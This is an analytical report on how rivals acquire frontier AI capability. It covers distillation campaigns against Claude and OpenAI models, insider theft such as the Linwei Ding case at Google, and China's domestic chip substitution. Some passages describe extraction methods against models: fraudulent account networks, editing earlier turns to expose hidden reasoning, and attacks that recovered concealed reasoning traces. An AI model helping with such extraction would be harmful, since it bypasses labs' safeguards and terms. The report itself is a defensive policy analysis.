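A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. In *reinforcement learning*, the student attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can check a sum or run a program, but an essay or a legal memo needs a judge. The developer can send the student's attempt to the teacher with a list of criteria and use the score it returns. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it does not have to imitate the teacher's wording, and it might overtake the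 teacher on tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

Finally, the teacher model can write problems for the student's reinforcement learning. This training requires many problems, each with a way to check the solution, and people are slow and expensive at producing them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some distillers want tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose.

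Companies routinely distill their own models, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems.

### Why secure weights do not help

A distiller never touches the weights. It collects answers that the lab sends to customers in the normal course of business. RAND's limit on outgoing data, which is meant to slow the theft of weights, would do little to stop this. Sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token, come to about 128 gigabytes, which could leave in a day and a half under a limit of one megabyte per second. In practice the answers go out over weeks to thousands of accounts, mixed with the answers to other customers. The limit would have to be high enough to serve all the paying customers, and it cannot distinguish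 an answer to a competitor from an answer to any other customer.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing it would. The distiller has to start with a decent model of its own and train it, and the result imitates some of the teacher's abilities. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation requires access to advanced chips.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It said the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

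DeepSeek is the best known of the three in the West, but it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's ability to code and use software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

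Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical details of the requests, in some cases with help from other companies, and said it was highly confident in each attribution. Outsiders cannot check the attributions without Anthropic's logs. SCSP, an American policy group, takes the threat seriously, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

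Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on advanced chips. It argued in the same post that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not prove that the controls have failed. That interest is little reason to think Anthropic fabricated the 16 million exchanges, but its claim about Chinese progress goes well beyond what a count of exchanges can support.

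OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a letter to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying reasoning traces and now combined artificial training data, large-scale cleaning of that data and training based on a judge's preferences between answers. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the letter said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported attempts to copy its Gemini models at about the same time. Accusations from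 three companies with separate logs are more convincing than an accusation from one, though all three compete with the firms they accuse.

None of the three Chinese developers had replied publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusation. Much of the other reaction was unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That agreement may reduce sympathy for Anthropic, but it is not evidence about whether the accounts existed.

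### Larger numbers and little official action

The alleged volumes grew quickly. In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
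|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | None | No count given | |

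These figures do not count training examples. In one ten-day period, Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, for example to help develop its training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of their own models. They kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the requests contained confidential data that the customers presumably would not have wanted an American company to see.

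The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says the campaigns began by late 2024 and describes distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The advisory is careless about dates in at least one place. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but it could not have used it for R1.

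On 30 September OpenAI published a case of its own, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract the reasoning that its models hide from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in late July. OpenAI said that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. It also said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection.

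Moonshot has denied part of the charge, telling Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the architecture, not distillation. The American agencies assert that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Neither side has published anything that would settle the dispute. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. By September, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China had publicly rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI.

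Washington has mostly responded to distillation with threats. In April the White House promised to share information with the labs and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, found this borderline funny because it committed the government only to exploring measures. In June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had been about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had still not blacklisted any of the developers over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, but for helping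 to modernise the Chinese military. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

### The price of 16 million answers

Anthropic has not published what the accused companies paid, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation produced 2,000 tokens of output, or about 1,500 words, and that the price was $15 per million tokens. Then

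16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 × $15 = $480,000

The total cost depends on the assumed answer length and price. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, as they might with long reasoning traces, the bill would be $2.4 million. Grades may be only a few words long, so they would cost less.

The calculation also leaves out the text the customer sends, which labs charge for separately. A coding exchange can include many pages of existing code. At 20,000 input tokens per exchange and an assumed $3 per million, the input would add $960,000 and bring the total to $1.44 million.

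The actual cost may have been much lower. Uren reports that Chinese customers of grey-market resellers pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for Claude, partly because the resellers collect free trial credits and sell their customers' conversations to model developers. Those discounts would reduce the $480,000 to between $48,000 and $144,000. Even the exchanges in the September count for Alibaba, over 151 million, would cost only about $4.5 million at full price under the original assumptions.

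These sums are tiny next to the cost of training a leading American model. The $480,000 is about 0.6 per cent of the $78 million for GPT-4 and about 0.24 per cent of the nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. These percentages are even lower than the Soviet scientists' 1 or 2 per cent, but they have a similar weakness, because they compare the cost of one input with the cost of a finished product. The distiller also has to pay for its own pretraining, its engineers, and the computing power to train on what it collects.

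DeepSeek's published training cost is a fairer comparison, because DeepSeek needed those other things too. It put the cost of V3 at $5.6 million, and $480,000 is about 9 per cent of that. NSA, CISA and FBI say the $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. But on the same assumptions, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost $4,500. If the accusations are right, DeepSeek surely collected answers from other companies as well, but the volume would have to be hundreds of times larger to change the total much. The objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model. That could be a lot, and nobody has published an estimate.

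None of this gives a cost-exchange ratio, which depends on what the lab must spend to restore its protection. A distiller who pays the full price is also a customer, so part of the money it spends on defeating the lab goes to the lab, something SDI's planners never had to consider.

### How much of the teacher reaches the student

The accusing companies have not shown how much the accused models gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, accepts that a particular campaign's effect is hard to measure from outside. The effect probably varies with the ability being copied, the design of the student model and the skill of the people using the data.

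In September Anthropic went further and said its own research had found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It also claimed that a student model's general reasoning can improve enough to help with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either. If that is right, a lab cannot prevent this just by refusing to answer questions on those subjects. But Anthropic did not publish the size of the improvement, the models it tested or the amount of data it used, so nobody else can judge how significant the uplift was.

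That finding would also make the number of exchanges a poor guide to what a developer has gained. A few thousand well-chosen reasoning traces could be more useful than millions of routine coding requests. DeepSeek could therefore have gained a lot from its small number of exchanges, perhaps as much as MiniMax gained from 13 million.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the official and the developers each have an obvious preference for one explanation. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains but warns that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of distillation.

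The timing gives the doubters some support. On SCSP's chart, the Chinese models had done most of their catching up by January 2025, only shortly after the earliest campaigns that the American agencies describe. Smaller or undetected efforts may have started sooner, but the roughly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in 2026 cannot explain progress from a year earlier.

Imitation is also limited by the teacher, because a developer that relies on another model's answers has to wait for someone else to build a better model. MiniMax's haste to reach the new Claude model suggests that answers from older models lose their value quickly. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. The limit is somewhat looser when the teacher grades the student's work or writes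 exercises, because the student can then improve through its own attempts.

### What the defences cost

Anthropic and OpenAI have several ways to make distillation harder, but neither company gives the cost of any of them in its public statements. Most of the burden probably falls on honest customers, some of whom will leave.

*Detection* means looking for accounts that behave like distillers. A single request to analyse some data looks ordinary, so Anthropic looks for coordinated activity, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of slightly different versions of that request. It also tries to trace suspicious traffic to a particular organisation, because a reseller can replace a banned account within hours.

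Wrongly flagging customers is expensive because distillers are rare. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It will catch 22,800 distillers and flag about 49,900 honest customers, more than two for each distiller caught. If a tenth of those customers leave and each paid $20 a month, the lab loses about $1.2 million a year, more than the estimated price of all the answers in the February accusation. Combining evidence from many accounts should reduce the error rate, but the lab still has to decide how sure it needs to be before it bans someone.

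NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use the model as much as they can, though an enthusiastic new customer may do the same. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which makes the data less useful without alerting them. But an innocent customer under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing why, which is a risky thing to do to people who rely on the product.

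*Hidden reasoning* deprives copiers of the most useful training material. Claude now gives summaries of its reasoning, and OpenAI encrypts its models' full traces. This also makes it harder for ordinary users to find mistakes in an answer. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting the model to reveal its reasoning. Some developers presumably had honest reasons for making such edits.

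Hiding the traces has not worked perfectly. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. Even a perfect fix would leave the final answers available for distillation, because customers must be able to read them.

*Identity checks* make each false account more expensive. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, whose special access programmes resellers had exploited. Labs would normally like to attract these users. Grey-market sellers supply false documents or recruit real people to pass the checks. Uren doubts that anything short of a ban on access would stop these sellers, because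 distillers are only some of their customers. Identity checks also do little to stop developers from buying records of genuine users' conversations with Claude, as SenseTime allegedly did.

*Withholding a model from sale* is the most reliable defence and the most expensive, because the lab gives up the income that is supposed to pay for its next model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. American export controls had a similar effect for a time in 2026, when they cut off access to Mythos and Fable. Uren observes that the controls would have prevented Chinese distillation only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models.

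A lab can also withhold a single ability. Anthropic gave Fable stronger safeguards against hacking requests, which presumably also inconvenience some legitimate security researchers. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

By late November the defences seemed to be having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in the Business Times, cited a source who said that better safeguards against distillation had partly held up GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model, which had been planned for release that month. This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, since blocking it would not cause a delay if it were useless. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and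 Zhipu did release a smaller update, GLM-5.4, the same week.

Zhipu's flagship was late while its intermediate release came out, which also fits poorly with one expert's expectations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expected the safeguards to hurt intermediate releases most, because these depend on post-training. He thought that flagship models, which need large pretraining runs, would suffer more from new American limits on the use of data centres abroad. One delay is too little to refute him, particularly as a flagship needs post-training too.

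As OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, Moonshot turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If those models are nearly as good and easier to reach, Anthropic's defences may delay Moonshot only a little, even though Anthropic still pays their full cost.

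## Insider recruitment: obtaining secrets and know-how through people

A rival can distill a model by collecting its answers, but those answers reveal little about how the lab trained the model or what hardware it used. The lab's employees know these things, and some of them can access the code, the chip designs or the weights. A rival can secretly recruit someone who still works at the lab, benefit from someone who leaves with stolen files, or offer an employee a better job. Hardening makes spying and theft more difficult, but it can do very little to stop a researcher from resigning and using what they remember elsewhere.

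### What people can take with them

In *covert recruitment*, a rival secretly pays or pressures an employee to pass on secrets while staying in the job. A well-placed recruit could supply new material for years, explain what it means, and perhaps help outsiders get access to the model weights. But few employees have the right access, and any of them might report the approach.

Peter Williams did something close to this in another industry. While an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, he sold its hacking tools to a Russian broker, and in 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. According to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026), the US Treasury sanctioned four people and three entities in February 2026 for acquiring and distributing such tools.

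*Theft by departing employees* usually happens once, shortly before they resign. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took trade secrets and consulted them in his next job at a Chinese start-up. He received eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Stolen documents can be detailed, but they go out of date, and the thief can no longer ask former colleagues about them.

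*Lawful hiring* brings skill and experience. A researcher who has trained several large models knows which methods worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American labs are, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. An employee may not use a former employer's trade secrets, even from memory, but the former employer will struggle to prove that an idea came from its lab.

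| Route | What it can deliver | Technical measures that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert recruitment | Code, designs and methods as they develop; weights if the recruit has access | Access limits, limits on outgoing data, monitoring |
| Theft by leavers | Documents, code and chip designs; weights only if controls are poor | Monitoring of copying, access limits |
| Lawful hiring | Training methods, judgement, knowledge of failed experiments | Almost none, though compartments limit what each person knows |

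### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that lets thousands of chips train an AI model together, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied such documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

The stolen secrets fell into seven categories, all concerned with Google's computing systems. They covered the design of its own AI chips (called TPUs), the machines built around them, its systems for connecting chips bought from another company, a custom networking card, and the software that assigns work across a data centre. They did not include a trained model, so they would have been more useful for building an AI supercomputer than for copying Google's Gemini.

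Accounts of the size of the theft differ. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists more than 500 files, and the new version a year later lists more than 1,000. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at roughly 14,000 pages, with 105 documents at the core of the case. After the trial, prosecutors cited more than 2,000 pages, probably counting only those that contained the trade secrets.

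It is not clear that anyone recruited Ding to steal. On 13 June 2022 he began receiving emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, who had offered him the job of chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding had begun copying Google's documents three weeks earlier. Talks may have started before the emails, and prosecutors said the company was already courting him, but the indictment describes no request for the documents.

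Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023, while still employed by Google, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In November he sent its members a document that described their experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google found out

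Google restricted sensitive documents to employees whose work required them, logged file transfers, and ran automated and human checks for suspicious behaviour. But Ding needed the documents for his work, so the limits on access did not stop him from reading them. He copied them for a year without Google noticing.

On 2 December 2023, during a trip to China, Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files or either Chinese company. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

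Google learned around 29 December that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Google already had the records that exposed him, so the delay came mostly from not examining them. A lab could fix that fairly cheaply, at least for thefts as large as this one. But the search that revealed the full theft followed news that he had given a public presentation, which a more careful thief would presumably have avoided.

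### The verdict and its partial reversal

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, officials called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Commenting on the conviction, FBI counterintelligence official Roman Rozhavsky warned American businesses of an "increasingly severe threat" from China.

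The defence had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. Ding's lawyer also told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage differ in whom the thief means to help. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, while stealing for a private company is only trade secret theft, the lesser offence. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand.

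The decision depended largely on dates. The espionage counts covered May 2022 to April 2023, but the government's evidence that Ding meant to help China included a November 2023 presentation that cited national AI policy, and a company memo about selling to state bodies and his application to a Shanghai talent programme, both from that December. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The trial produced no sign that his Chinese colleagues worked for the state.

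In an earlier order, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding wanted to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). This commercial motive makes the case a better example of theft by a departing employee than of a state recruiting a spy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still copied documents for a year unnoticed, so an intelligence service would probably have done better against the same controls.

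### The sentence and the sanctions

Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, reports that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria gave Ding a prison term one day short of a year, with two years under supervision after his release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay just over $189,000 in restitution related to Google. Reports of his fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000.

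Courts have given much longer sentences when the secrets were military. Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting missile launches, was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The sentences of Ding and Kim suggest that stealing commercial AI secrets risks about a year in prison, though the maximum is ten years per count.

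The case was still open in the autumn. The Justice Department appealed against the espionage acquittals, and on 19 October the State Department used a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets to impose sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

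The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for shares. MiraclePlus denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a November 2023 agreement that gave an affiliate of MiraclePlus 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The denial and the indictment could both be true if the parties signed the agreement but the money never arrived, since Google exposed Ding a few weeks later. Either way, the sanctions give foreign investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

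### When AI companies sue each other

American labs also accuse one another of taking secrets through staff. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. These are xAI's claims, not findings by a court.

A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, finding that it described possible misconduct by former xAI employees but not by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a new version.

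This seriously limits what a lab can do in court. It may be able to stop a former employee from using particular files, but to hold the new employer responsible, it has to show more than a suspicious pattern of hiring. A civil suit offers even less protection against a company in China, which can ignore an American court more easily than OpenAI can.

### What recruitment costs the rival

Rongshu offered Ding $14,800 a month, or $177,600 a year, plus a bonus and shares. The salary alone is about 0.2 per cent of what GPT-4 cost to train. But it was for an executive's job, not for stolen files, and neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan is known to have built anything with Google's documents, so it is closer to the price of a chance at useful secrets than of the secrets themselves.

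Lawful hiring can cost far more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, and Meta disputed his description. But if the figure was roughly right, hiring one sought-after researcher could cost more than training GPT-4 did. A rival would get better value from hiring some of the many less famous engineers who also understand how a lab works. China has staffed its effort to build chip-making tools in much the same way.

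High pay at the leading labs also makes bribery more expensive. An engineer with $7 million in shares has little reason to risk prison for a salary from Rongshu. A rival could still look for someone with debts, a grievance, political sympathies or relatives it can threaten, and pay matters less to such people. Ding seems to have wanted to run a company, and an employer cannot easily remove that motive by raising salaries.

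### What protection costs the lab

No leading lab has published what it spends on vetting and monitoring its staff, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose 2,000 people have access to a lab's research and each costs the lab $1 million a year. Checking their backgrounds every five years, at $10,000 per check, would cost 2,000 × $10,000 ÷ 5 = $4 million a year. A monitoring team of 25 people at $400,000 each would cost another $10 million a year.

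Dividing the research into *compartments*, so that employees see only the projects they work on, would probably cost more than both. If it made the staff 3 per cent less productive, the lab would lose 2,000 × $1 million × 0.03 = $60 million a year. The total for all three would be $74 million, with more than four fifths of it due to slower research.

On these assumptions the lab spends more than 400 times what Rongshu offered Ding. The same checks work against every rival and every disloyal employee, so this figure is not a cost-exchange ratio. If a rival doubles its offers from ten to twenty, the lab does not have to double its monitoring team. The first million dollars a rival spends on recruitment may force the lab to set up an expensive programme, but the tenth million may add almost nothing to the lab's costs.

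Monitoring also makes each success more expensive for the rival. If one in four attempts at Rongshu's price used to produce a useful theft, and better monitoring reduces this to one in forty, the average price of a success rises from about $710,000 to $7.1 million. Employees who know the lab will probably catch them would also demand more money, and intelligence services would have to risk more of their officers and contacts.

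This is a strong argument against treating insider recruitment as an easy way around hardening. RAND's higher security levels include checks on insiders, so covert recruitment is harder at a lab that meets those levels. But even $7.1 million is only a tenth of what GPT-4 cost to train, and a government that badly wanted the secrets could pay it several times over.

The argument also applies mainly to people who copy files. The factors in the calculation don't make it harder to hire a researcher openly, and strict compartments may even make it easier, because some researchers will prefer an employer that lets them talk to their colleagues. To keep its researchers, a lab can offer higher pay, more interesting work, or shares that employees lose if they leave early. The lab has to pay for these measures for every employee it wants to keep, including the many who never meant to leave.

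### Who would have to pass the vetting

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo classified researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, by where they took their first degree. Of these researchers, 47 per cent had studied in China and 18 per cent in the United States. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had graduated from Chinese universities and 37 per cent from American ones.

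Conference authors only roughly represent the staff of a frontier lab, which publishes less than it used to and employs many engineers who write no papers. A first degree from China also does not establish a person's current citizenship. But given these figures, vetting based on nationality or foreign ties would very likely affect a large share of a lab's best researchers.

Strict vetting could reduce the number of foreign staff. Requiring an American security clearance would exclude most of them, since clearances normally go only to citizens. A milder rule might let them stay, but questions about relatives or the limits on travel that RAND's researchers expect at the highest levels of security could make them feel distrusted and lead some to leave.

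Ding's history shows that screening at hiring would achieve little. He came to the United States as a student in 2010, worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and had been at Google for three years before he copied anything. Only continued monitoring could have caught him. A lab can monitor everyone, regardless of nationality, which would also catch American insiders such as disgruntled employees.

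### Whether researchers would leave

The evidence on whether suspicion drives researchers away comes mostly from universities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage and technology theft that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese connections. One was Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee. After a jury failed to reach a verdict, a judge acquitted him in 2021 because the evidence was insufficient to show that he had knowingly broken disclosure rules, according to the American Institute of Physics. The department ended the campaign in 2022.

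The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and about 61 per cent had thought of leaving. The survey went out through an organisation that defends Asian American academics, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Many scientists who think of leaving may also never do so.

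Researchers' actual behavior looks less alarming. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, even though those years included most of the China Initiative and a sharp decline in US-China relations. High pay, powerful computers and good colleagues were apparently enough to keep most of them.

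That result is better evidence about people who already have careers in America than about students deciding where to begin one. In MacroPolo's data, the share of leading researchers who worked in the United States fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. China's universities and technology companies had grown, and more of their graduates could find good work at home. Strict vetting at AI labs cannot have caused the shift, because it hardly existed then. But the trend means that a Chinese researcher who dislikes an American lab's rules now has better alternatives.

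Prosecutions can add to the distrust even when the defendant is guilty. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Judge Chhabria said at an April 2025 hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country. He later upheld the theft convictions. A Chinese-born researcher could accept that verdict and still worry about how the government would treat an honest mistake.

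Losing even a few staff could outweigh the benefit of vetting. A lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 380 had studied in China, would lose 19 people if vetting made one in twenty of those 380 leave. Most would probably join other American labs or go to Europe. But if only four went to China, they would lawfully take years of experience with the lab's methods. The lab would have to weigh that against the thefts vetting had prevented, and a rival may learn more about training methods from four experts who want to help than from one frightened thief.

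Vetting employees is a better tradeoff for model weights than for know-how. A departing researcher cannot remember a trillion numbers, so a lab that vets the few people able to copy the weights gains a lot of protection and drives away very few employees.

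## Domestic substitution: building chips and models at home

A researcher who moves from an American lab to a Chinese one brings years of experience but still needs computers to train a model. The best AI chips come from American companies, and the US government restricts their sale to China. The Chinese government wants to end this dependence by producing everything at home, from the machines that print circuits to the finished models. This is much slower and more expensive than distillation or recruitment. The effort began as a response to export controls, before AI labs had done much to harden themselves.

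### What a country would have to replace

A country that wants to train advanced models without foreign help needs six things.

| Link in the chain | What it does | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on silicon | ASML | Aishengna, SMEE |
| Chip factories | Turn the printed silicon into working chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, Hua Hong |
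| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, Huawei |
| AI accelerators | Do the calculations that train and run models | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Software | Lets programmers use the accelerators | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) |
| Models | Turn computing power into something people can use | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |

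The scarcest input limits total output. A company with a warehouse full of processors can finish only as many accelerators as it has memory for.

### Lithography

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each one has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 to $300 million, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

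Chinese factories therefore rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best machines hold water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the pattern. They can print chips of the 28-nanometre generation in a single exposure. To reach the 7-nanometre generation, a factory has to expose the same layer of the chip several times, which takes longer and costs more.

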